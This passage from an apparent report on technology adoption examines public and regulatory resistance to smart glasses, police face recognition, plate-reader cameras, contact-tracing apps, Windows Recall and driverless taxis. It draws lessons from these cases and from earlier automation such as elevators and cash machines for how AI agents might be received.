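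Wearers have also lost privacy. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* recounts Swedish news reports that contractors in Kenya were reviewing intimate footage from Meta's glasses. More than 70 people, including buyers, have since sued Meta, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026).

Face recognition would further increase the risk to bystanders. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, linked Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face search engine and used them to identify strangers. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning its own face recognition feature, called "Name Tag" internally. Norway's government was considering a ban on face recognition in public spaces by August, according to Le360's *Smart glasses could face tighter rules over privacy concerns* (2026).

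### From manners to rules

Early in the summer of 2026, regulators mostly appealed to good manners. CNIL advised people wearing smart glasses to tell those nearby, to switch the glasses off when they would switch off a phone, and to avoid wearing them where nobody expects them. Roccia wrote that the best defense was people's judgment and the test of social acceptance, but did not find this reassuring.

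Rules followed within months. The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026) lists many of them:

- New York's state courts banned smart glasses from 20 July, including prescription pairs, which visitors must hand over at the door. Courts in England and Wales prohibit Meta's glasses under their restrictions on taking images.
- British cinema operators began restricting them in August, and Oslo banned them in schools.
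- Norway's government announced in October that it would propose a temporary ban in places such as parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres.
- The Dutch privacy regulator studied six models and in November advised consumers not to buy smart glasses at all.

The British Parliament will ban wearable devices with cameras on its estate from 7 December, except for medical needs and disability, RTL Today reported in *UK parliament bans smart glasses on its grounds* (2026). The ban covers pin badges and some earbuds but not phones or current smartwatches, according to Emirates 24|7's *UK Parliament bans smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026).

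These rules reflect social acceptability to different degrees. Courts already restricted filming, and cinemas want to stop piracy, so both would probably have acted even if the public had liked the glasses. Oslo's ban is closer to a moral objection. The city said it did not want children to become "extras in Meta's data collection", according to The Peninsula's *Oslo bans smart glasses in schools* (2026).

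Bans in places such as courthouses don't stop anyone from buying smart glasses, but they make the glasses less useful. A phone can go into a pocket, but someone with prescription smart glasses has to bring a second pair or go without, and each new ban makes that more of a nuisance. Shops can also restrict supply. The Dutch optician chain Hans Anders has reportedly stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium.

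Governments have also declined to act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against recording with such devices in places like changing rooms because he thought its definition of a wearable recorder was too broad. Ambrose (2026) calls the demands for bans part of a "tech panic cycle" and argues that existing laws can deal with misuse (*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*). Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position, but the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen says she is confident in the current rules. Meanwhile, member states are backing changes to data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on footage from the glasses (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

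### Pins and pendants

Startups have also sold AI devices that people wear on their clothes or around the neck. Humane launched its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. It had a camera, a microphone and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. The reviewer Marques Brownlee called it the worst product he had ever reviewed, and others complained that it was slow, ran hot and gave wrong answers. The Verge reported that between May and August 2024 customers returned more pins than they bought. HP bought most of the company's remaining assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working that month.

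Humane's pin is weak evidence that social acceptability slows deployment, because it disappointed the people who bought it. It also had a light that showed when it was recording, and too few people wore one in public for strangers to form an opinion.

Friend, a $129 pendant that listens constantly and sends its wearer chatty messages about what it hears, is a better candidate for a device held back by social acceptability. In September 2025 the company spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, and people covered them in graffiti about surveillance and finding real friends. By that autumn it had sold only about 3,000 pendants, which the price probably doesn't explain. In *I Hate My AI Friend* (2025), Wired's two reviewers disliked the pendant's snide personality, which is a fault in the product, but someone also accused one of them of wearing a wire. The graffiti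 mixed objections to the microphone with objections to the idea of an artificial friend, and a version that recorded nothing would resolve only the first.

### Why people accept smartwatches

Smartwatches have met almost none of this resistance. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 37 percent of US adults had one in February 2026. That is roughly 100 million people, several times as many as have bought Meta's glasses worldwide. A smartwatch collects a great deal of data, including heart rate, sleep and location, but nearly all of it is about the wearer, who chose to buy the watch and benefits from it.

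| Device | Who bears the privacy cost | Can people nearby tell? | Looks ordinary? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch | Mostly the wearer | Little to notice | Yes | 37% of US adults own one |
| Google Glass | Bystanders and wearer | They could see the device | No | Off sale after 21 months |
| Meta's camera glasses | Mostly bystanders | Often not | Yes | Over 7 million sold in 2025, and a growing list of bans |
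| Humane AI Pin | Bystanders and wearer | Yes, from a light | No | Shut down after 10 months |
| Friend | Bystanders and wearer | They could see the pendant | No | About 3,000 sold by autumn 2025 |

Five products are too few to separate this many causes, especially as the odd-looking ones were also the least useful. Still, ordinary looks go with better sales in every row, while a burden on bystanders does not prevent sales. Meta's glasses burden bystanders the most and have far outsold Glass. That burden does seem to predict rules, which arrived about three years after the glasses went on sale.

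A signal that warns bystanders they are being recorded also shows them whom to blame, so a company that wants sales has a reason to keep it faint. The European regulators have now recommended noticeable lights or sounds. If manufacturers comply, strangers will again know who is filming them, and it will become clearer whether people have got used to camera glasses or just haven't been noticing them.

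Some AI note-taking programs join a video call as a named participant whom everyone can see, while others record the sound on the user's own laptop. If the pattern seen with smart glasses holds, the visible programs should draw complaints early, and the hidden ones should spread faster until a leaked recording or a lawsuit leads employers to write a rule.

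## Surveillance and data-collecting technologies

Camera glasses sold in the millions because buyers did not need the consent of the people they filmed. Police forces do not need that consent to put up cameras either. Phone app users, however, usually decide about their own data. Both situations will arise with AI agents, because employers and hospitals will choose many of them on behalf of staff and patients, while individuals will install others for themselves.

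### Police face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its police from using face recognition. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis, Portland and others followed within two years. Campaigners pointed to tests in which the software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. They also objected to the police being able to identify anyone on the street, a problem that more accurate software makes worse.

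Several bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. Virginia all but banned local police from using it in 2021 and allowed it again from July 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council let police use it to investigate violent offenses. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that some officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around bans still in force by asking neighboring forces to run searches for them. The number of bans therefore overstates how much use they prevented.

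British police, by contrast, are expanding their use of live face recognition, in which cameras compare every passer-by with a watchlist. According to POST, which briefs the British Parliament on science, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it by March 2026, and it scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024. In January the government announced 40 more camera vans. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment, in Bath, for 25 November. London's Metropolitan Police wants fixed cameras in the West End by the end of the year. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers are now trying a handheld version.

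Police use of live facial recognition has led to arrests, but the rate varies a lot. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Statewatch (2026) cites figures from Essex of 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans, or one in about 19,000.

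Only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were false, but eight of those involved Black people. The BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that the force called the imbalance statistically insignificant. On a simple test, that is true only if close to half of the people scanned were Black. Some London neighborhoods might come near that share, but the city as a whole does not.

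Opponents have won some limits. The Court of Appeal ruled against covert use of facial recognition in 2020, so police forces now have to announce their cameras. But the Metropolitan Police has since defeated a court challenge to its own use. In November 2026 the government promised a law specific to the technology, a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). These rules may well speed up adoption, since forces now rely on a patchwork of older laws.

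Public opinion helps to explain the difference from San Francisco. In Home Office research from 2025, 64 percent of the public supported police use of face recognition and 11 percent opposed it. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns, including errors and racial bias. People can worry about a technology and still want the police to have it, so forecasters who treat every concern as opposition will overestimate resistance.

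### Number-plate cameras

Some American cities have turned against cameras that read number plates. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies the cameras and a searchable database that police in different places can share. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use them, according to *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts*, the campaign site Stop Flock's summary of NPR reporting.

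Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that objections grew as the federal government stepped up immigration enforcement and residents learned that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched local data. Reports of police misuse added to the objections. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors charged an officer with 100 felonies over misuse of Flock data. In Los Angeles, an audit found that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles the system had wrongly flagged as stolen.

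Most counts of cancellations come from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, run by the anti-surveillance group Secure Justice. By the end of August 2026, the group had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August, according to TechSpot. Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Both states have Republican governors, while many of the earlier cancellations came from left-leaning cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* that voters rejected the cameras in several local referendums in November.

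By December nearly 300 agencies, only about 6 percent of the 5,000, had cancelled or dropped contracts, according to WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, fewer agencies left in the three months after August than in August itself. The company's workforce has shrunk by a larger share, from around 1,600 before October to about 1,000 after a second round of cuts on 2 December. Even so, ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributes the cuts to slower growth than the company expected, and drones are now its fastest-growing product.

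Some cities are rejecting Flock Safety but may keep using license plate readers. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that Los Angeles said in July it would not renew its contract because the terms gave Flock ownership of the data, but that its police were still negotiating in September. Diaz's *Flock Safety alternatives* (2026) describes rival camera companies that see an opening. Flock promises a product to prevent misuse of its readers. If cancellations stop after that, much of the resistance was performance-based, because people who object to a record of everyone's journeys will not care how well Flock guards it.

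### Face scans at airports

The US government installs face scanners at airports, but many travelers can refuse them. By 2024, the Transportation Security Administration had machines that compare a traveler's face with an identity document at more than 80 airports, and it planned to reach over 400. Anyone who declines gets an ordinary check by an officer. Declining requires speaking up in a security line, which probably deters many people who would tap "no" on a phone. Non-citizens have had no choice at the border since 26 December 2025, when a rule took effect that lets officers photograph them whenever they enter or leave the country.

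### Contact-tracing apps

In 2020, governments needed millions of people to install a Covid-19 app that recorded whom they met. Phones near each other swapped random codes over Bluetooth, and the app warned people whose phones had been close to an infected person's. In the centralized design, an infected person's phone sent the codes it had collected to a health authority, whose server worked out whom to warn. In the decentralized design, an infected person's phone published only its own codes and other phones checked whether they had received any of them, so the government never learned who had met whom.

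Uptake differed enormously:

| Country and app | Design | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| France, StopCovid | Centralized | About 4% of the population had downloaded it by October 2020 |
| Australia, COVIDSafe | Centralized | About 27% registered |
| England and Wales, NHS COVID-19 | Decentralized | 28% used it regularly by the end of 2020 |
| Finland, Koronavilkku | Decentralized | About 45% had downloaded it by late 2020 |
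| Singapore, TraceTogether | Centralized | Almost 80% by January 2021 |

Download figures overstate how many people use the apps, since many install an app and then switch Bluetooth off. The more private design seems to go with higher uptake, except in Singapore, where people increasingly needed the app or a matching token to enter workplaces and shopping malls. In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, despite earlier assurances. It limited this by law to serious crimes, and the program continued.

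France kept the centralized design for its second app, TousAntiCovid. The app spread to tens of millions of phones, helped greatly by its ability to hold the health pass people needed to enter a café. Usefulness and compulsion apparently mattered more to adoption than where the data went.

Britain's change of design also had less to do with public objections than with privacy rules set by Apple and Google. Britain tested a centralized app on the Isle of Wight, but Apple restricted how such apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and the app detected only 4 percent of iPhones. In June 2020 the government abandoned it for the decentralized system that Apple and Google had built.

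Surveys had suggested that uptake would be much higher. In *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann et al., 2020), about three quarters of roughly 6,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States said they would probably or definitely install such an app. Regular use in England and Wales reached little more than a third of that share, and downloads of France's first app reached about a twentieth. The respondents answered at the height of the first wave and were imagining an app that worked. By the time the real apps arrived, cases had often fallen and the benefit to any one user was hard to see.

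### Apple's tracking prompt and devices in the home

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has one button to allow tracking and another to ask the app not to track. The analytics company Flurry estimated that about 12 percent of users worldwide allowed tracking in the first weeks, and about a quarter a year later. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, got figures above 40 percent by counting differently. By either count, most people refused when refusing took one tap and the app worked just as well afterwards.

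In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, Facebook's parent company, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Its revenue dipped that year, then rose 16 percent in 2023, partly because it had rebuilt its advertising to depend less on the lost data. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found that most still contained much the same tracking software. Users could now refuse tracking, but the advertising business adapted within about two years.

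Companies could sell smart speakers and doorbells without the consent of everyone the devices might record. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 35 percent of US adults had a smart speaker and 18 percent had a doorbell with AI features. People kept buying smart speakers after Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employees listened to some recordings. A doorbell benefits its owner but also records neighbors and delivery workers.

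Amazon's Ring advertised a feature for finding lost dogs during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers saw it as a tool for finding people. Ring then dropped a planned link with Flock, which makes license-plate readers. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) connects this episode to cancellations in Boston, Santa Clara and Flagstaff. But the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization that campaigns against the cameras, dates Flagstaff's vote to December 2025, so the backlash to the advertisement can't explain that cancellation.

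### Windows Recall

Recall is probably the closest existing product to an AI agent that watches its user. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for the new Copilot+ PCs. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds and let users search the screenshots later by describing what they remembered. An agent handling someone's work would need much the same record.

Microsoft planned to switch Recall on by default in June. Security researchers quickly found that it kept much of its data unencrypted on the computer, and Alexander Hagenah published a tool, TotalRecall, that extracted it. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, the exposed data included passwords and screenshots of credit card numbers. Microsoft pulled Recall from the June launch, missed a new October date, showed testers a redesigned version in November and released it in April 2025, according to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss.

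The redesign met many of the objections. Recall now stays off until the user turns it on, it encrypts its screenshots, and opening them requires a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains that an icon shows when Recall is saving and that users can pause it. The objections delayed Recall by about ten months and changed its default setting. The argument over security has continued, and when a new version of TotalRecall appeared in March 2026, Microsoft replied that the tool did not bypass any protection.

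Someone whose messages appear on a Recall user's screen cannot turn Recall off, and could not practically ask every contact to do so. In May 2025 a third company, Signal, protected users of its messaging app by blocking screenshots of the Windows version by default, using a feature designed to stop people copying films.

Microsoft does not seem to have published how many people use Recall, so there is little evidence about later use. Windows Central's *You won* reports that the company is rethinking Recall. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft stops aggressive AI push on Windows 11*, Microsoft believes the current version has not succeeded as intended and may give it another form or name. That could mean people still distrust it, but they may also rarely need to search their old screens, and only newer computers can run it.

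### The privacy paradox

People often say they care about privacy but still give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, for example, 71 percent of US adults expected AI to make personal information less secure, yet 49 percent used chatbots.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes an experiment within a project that gave undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 each in bitcoin. The researchers asked 3,108 of the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza to share with those friends. The offer made students much more willing to give genuine addresses, and it worked about as well on those who had said they cared about privacy. The order in which a web page listed digital wallets also influenced which one students chose, even when another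 would have better suited their stated preferences.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people who say they value privacy but give away personal data are not contradicting themselves. Someone who gives an email address to one project has judged one small risk, which tells us little about how much they value privacy in general. People also face too many requests for data to manage each one. Solove may be right about what people value, but a forecaster still has to predict these small decisions, because adoption consists of them.

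Contact-tracing apps had the opposite problem, because people said they would take part and then did not. In both cases, most people seem to have done whatever took the least effort. Installing an app takes some effort, and so does withholding an email address when offered pizza.

### Taxi drivers in Senegal

Privacy objections are stronger when a particular person will see the data and can act on it. Houeix (2026), in *Asymmetric Information and Digital Technology Adoption*, studied taxi drivers in Dakar, who usually rent a car for a fixed weekly sum and keep the rest of their earnings. The owner can't see those earnings, so a driver can claim a bad week and pay less. Houeix and the payment company Wave offered drivers a way to take fares by phone. This roughly halved the cost of handling cash, which had been about 10 percent of profits, but it also created a record that the owner might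 see.

Half the drivers refused the offer by withholding the owner's phone number, which Wave needed to open the account. Houeix later made the same offer to 433 of these drivers and assured a randomly selected group that the owner would not see their transactions. The assurance nearly doubled adoption. Because the group was chosen at random, cost or poor software can't explain the difference, which makes this unusually clean evidence that making users' data visible to others can slow adoption.

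The drivers who refused were poorer, carried fewer passengers and had less schooling than those who accepted. They had good reason to worry, because in a second experiment surveyors saw drivers on the road 38 percent more often when owners could view every transaction. Houeix estimates that forcing everyone to adopt with the records visible would leave the weaker drivers 8 percent worse off. Hiding the records would lead most drivers to adopt and raise total welfare more than forced adoption would. Wave later hid the records by default.

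The drivers were protecting their income as much as their privacy. In a World Bank blog post, Houeix extends the argument to software that tracks employees. An office AI agent that logs each task could have the same effect, because staff who think the log will count against them can keep their work out of it.

### When privacy objections win

Four conditions seem to help people who object: an easy way to refuse, someone to blame, organized opponents and an alternative that works.

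| Case | How to refuse | Whom people blame | Organized opponents | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's prompt | One tap | The app | Privacy groups, and Apple itself | Same app without tracking | Most users refuse |
| Taxi payments | Withhold a phone number | The car's owner | None | Cash | Half refused |
| Windows Recall | Leave it off | Microsoft | Security researchers | Ordinary search | Ten-month delay, off by default |
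| Number-plate cameras | A council vote | Flock | Many local groups | Rival cameras, or none | About 6% of agencies have left |
| UK police face recognition | Avoid the area | The police | Several national groups | Ordinary police work | Still spreading |
| US airport face scans | Ask an officer | TSA | Some | Check by hand | Still spreading |

Ease of refusal matters most. Refusing is easy in the first four cases and impossible or awkward in the last two. A city can drop Flock by ending a contract, without passing a law or proving that the cameras do harm, whereas a Londoner who dislikes face recognition has to persuade Parliament or a court.

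Organized opposition matters mainly when an institution decides whether to use a technology. The taxi drivers needed no campaign because each of them could block the technology alone. A single resident cannot cancel a city's contract, so opponents have to bring many residents to council meetings, as groups such as the ACLU have done in many states.

A campaign is easier when there is someone to blame, but the technology can then survive under another name, as Flock's rivals hope. A working alternative can have a similar drawback. Cash let the drivers do without digital payments altogether, but a city that switches to another brand of camera is still using the technology.

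Six cases can't establish a rule, and well-known controversies make privacy resistance look more common than it is. Thousands of agencies have kept their license plate readers without controversy. Still, employees will often be better placed than Londoners to resist when an employer introduces an AI agent that learns from their screens and messages. They can't vote the agent out, but it needs their cooperation to learn the job, just as Wave needed the owner's phone number.

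## Earlier automation and other contested technologies

Some earlier machines, like AI agents in offices, depended on people's cooperation. Automatic elevators required passengers to push the buttons, and automatic telephone exchanges required customers to dial. In each of the six cases below, years passed between the first working version and common use, and people have blamed at least part of the delay on public resistance.

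| Technology | First worked | Became common | What filled most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic elevators | 1890s in small buildings, about 1950 in tall offices | 1960s | Coordinating many cars, perhaps some fear |
| Automatic telephone exchanges (US) | 1892 | About 1940 | Rebuilding the phone company around them |
| Cash machines (US) | 1969 | Early 1990s | Linking machines and banks in networks |
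| Self-checkout (US) | 1992 | 2010s | Cost, theft and the extra work for shoppers |
| Driverless taxis (US) | 2020 | Not yet | Building up fleets, and permits |
| Genetically modified food in Europe | 1996 | Never | Supermarkets, labels and national vetoes |

### Elevators

In the popular account, elevator passengers were too frightened to ride without an operator. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) carried a version in which the industry had a driverless elevator by 1900, but people walked in, saw nobody at the controls and walked out. IEEE REACH's *The Electric Elevator* (2019) describes people who already feared electricity and tall buildings, and now had to trust electricity inside a tall building.

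People did ride in elevators without operators, though the fear of doing so was probably real. According to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, owners of private houses installed these elevators first, and small apartment buildings followed, within about two decades of the 1890s. The early machines generally answered one call at a time, which was fine in a house. In a twenty-story office building at nine in the morning, hundreds of people wanted to go up at once, so human operators had to coordinate the cars.

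The historian Gray reports in Elevator World that engineers at Otis, the elevator manufacturer, finished one of the first automatic traffic control systems in early 1925. Otis launched a publicity campaign the next year. Yet office buildings mostly kept their operators until Otis put a fully automatic group of elevators into a Dallas office tower in 1950. Fear could account for some of the 25-year delay, but so could the Depression and the Second World War, when few office towers went up.

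Operators' unions may have sped up the adoption of automatic elevators. In 1945 a strike by New York's elevator operators brought the city to a halt and reportedly cost $100 million in taxes. The strike gave landlords a new reason to buy elevators that didn't need operators.

### Telephone exchanges

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and the first exchange to use one opened in La Porte, Indiana, the next year. He also offered it to the Bell System, which became AT&T's near-monopoly. According to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, Bell did not reply. Its managers thought that operators gave better service than any machine could, and that dialing pushed work onto the customer.

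The managers' second worry was about acceptability, and events elsewhere suggest they overestimated the problem. Independent phone companies had customers dialing for themselves in cities such as Los Angeles by about 1904, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that AT&T mechanized more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. The company converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

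The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross looked for the reasons in a second paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). They found that AT&T's production system had grown up around its telephone operators, so the company had to adapt nearly everything else it did before it could replace them. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew.

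Bell's refusal to adopt a working machine for a quarter of a century is the best documented of the six cases, and stigma played little part in it. Bell's situation was close to that of a firm whose AI agent can answer complaints but cannot reach the billing system. A forecaster who knew only about the refusal might easily have blamed it on attitudes.

### Cash machines and self-checkout

Barclays opened the first cash machine in north London in 1967, and Chemical Bank introduced the machines to the United States in 1969. Early machines worked offline and served only one bank's customers. They became much more useful once banks linked them to live accounts and to each other's networks, mostly in the 1980s. By 1995 about 60 percent of US households used them, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Customers who disliked the machines could still go to a teller, which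 must have made the change easier to accept.

An American supermarket installed self-checkout in 1992, and most large chains had it by the 2010s. It handled roughly 30 percent of grocery transactions in 2021, according to the Food Industry Association (FMI). But the British chain Booths removed it from nearly all its stores in 2023, saying that customers preferred to deal with people, and the American chain Dollar General cut it back in 2024 because of theft.

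Cash machines save customers from queuing, while self-checkout has them do the cashier's work without pay. Better scanners don't reduce the objection to unpaid work, though a shorter queue can outweigh it.

### What forecasters expected of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the nearest precedent for AI agents. They act without supervision, their mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to their use, and governments can ban them.

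Forecasts of driverless cars were far too early. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that General Motors planned a driverless ride service for that year. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, started charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018 with a person at the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. The delay happened because the cars were not good enough. Fear cannot explain it, because until then the public had no driverless service to refuse.

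### Fear and ridership

The motoring organization AAA has asked American drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The table shows the survey results alongside the number of weekly paid rides Waymo has announced.

| Year | Drivers afraid to ride | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | No public service |
| Late 2017 | 63% | No public service |
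| Spring 2018 | 73% | No public service |
| 2022 | 55% | No figure |
| 2023 | 68% | About 10,000 (May) |
| 2024 | 66% | 100,000 (August) |
| 2025 | 61% | 250,000 (April) |

The 2017 and 2018 figures come from Fortune (2017) and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), those for 2022 to 2024 from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and the latest from the radio station KQAK. The 2018 jump came after an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The 2025 survey covered 888 people and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book, so small changes such as the drop from 66 to 61 percent could be chance.

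Ridership grew while fear stayed high. Rides rose 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, and the share of frightened drivers fell by 7 points at most. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50 percent more than a year earlier.

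A taxi service doesn't need most people to like it. In AAA's 2025 survey, 13 percent said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, which would be about 35 million US adults. Waymo doesn't publish national figures, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's attempt to estimate its fleets. If 4 million trips a month is right, and only a quarter of those 35 million people live where Waymo operates, they would each need to ride about once every nine weeks. The majority's fear matters only when the company runs out of willing customers or when people vote on the basis of that fear.

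Waymo may be having more trouble finding willing customers in California. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in September were only 8 percent above April's peak, and that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in the third quarter were without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. One possible reason is that the fleet has outgrown demand. Another is that Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and its cars may have been badly placed when they returned. Cars also drive without passengers when preparing to serve new areas.

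Driverless taxis have plenty of room to grow if people get over their doubts. In a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in spring 2026, 5 percent had used one in the past year and 28 percent had used Uber or Lyft, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). Only 9 percent rated driverless cars safe from accidents. But 21 percent of women thought them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for services with a driver. Some passengers therefore find the ride more acceptable without a driver, which surveys about fear of the technology would miss.

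### Does experience reduce the fear?

In a February 2026 Pew survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Much of that difference must come from who chooses to ride. Overall, 71 percent of adults were not too or not at all comfortable with riding in one.

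In San Francisco, support for driverless taxis rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent, according to polls in GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is a civic group that favors the cars, but a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters found similar attitudes. Mass Transit reports that 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing and 18 percent reacted negatively. Support grew partly because residents had got used to the cars and partly because Waymo's rival Cruise, one of whose cars had dragged a pedestrian along a street in October 2023, had left the city.

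*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) found that U.S. drivers' comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell over those years. Over the same period, their preference for and trust in systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises grew, and their worry about those systems declined. If AI follows the same pattern, people could come to like assistants more without becoming more willing to let agents act alone.

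Drivers named malfunction as their main concern at every level of automation, which suggests performance-based resistance. But in July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, according to Axios (2026), and earlier studies had suggested the same. Yet the share of Americans who consider driverless vehicles the safest option fell from 18 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in the Gallup poll that the Miami Herald describes. Most people see news of crashes but never see crash rates. Objections to poor performance can therefore persist for years after performance improves, at least among people who have no chance to try the technology.

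YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo was getting worse even as more of them would consider using it. Trust in driverless cars also depends on the task. J.D. Power found that 54 percent of the consumers it surveyed had high trust in a driverless car to pick up food, compared with 31 percent for transporting children.

### Vandalism, city politics and permits

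In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and in February 2024 a crowd burned one in Chinatown. During the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, people set fire to several more. Hubbard cites an analysis that found that ridership in California was depressed until that September, so the vandalism and unrest probably set the service back by about a summer but did not stop it.

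In August 2023 California's regulator let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. The city objected, but the decision belonged to the state. Two months later the state suspended Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. The city has since become more welcoming, and its mayor, Daniel Lurie, let Waymo carry passengers on Market Street from August 2025 (City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*). A city supervisor still wanted counties to have the power to refuse robotaxis, according to KQED's *Waymos*.

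In a 2026 survey of 8,567 adults by the TBD National Center, a transport research center at the University of Texas, three in four said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

Driverless taxis also create new opponents as they succeed. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the market may explain part of the decline, but the drivers are still likely to oppose Waymo.

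Permits have delayed Waymo. In mid-August 2026, California's regulator approved its expansion into San Diego and other places. About two weeks later, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, Waymo announced public rides in San Diego, Denver and Tampa on the same day, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

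Making the cars work took the first eight of the fourteen years since Brin's forecast. Most of the remaining time went to building and testing fleets city by city. Permits took months in some places and longer in New York. Public fear seems to have affected deployment mainly through politics. Getting permission could account for a larger share of the delay for AI agents in workplaces, because a company can add agents as fast as it can rent computing power.

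### Genetically modified food in Europe

Fear of driverless cars has not stopped people who want to ride in them, but European shoppers who would have bought genetically modified (GM) food have mostly lost the chance.

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling GM tomato paste. They labeled it clearly and priced it below ordinary paste, and it sold well. The same year, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Campaigners such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and then newspapers, turned public suspicion towards GM food. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the large supermarkets followed within about a year.

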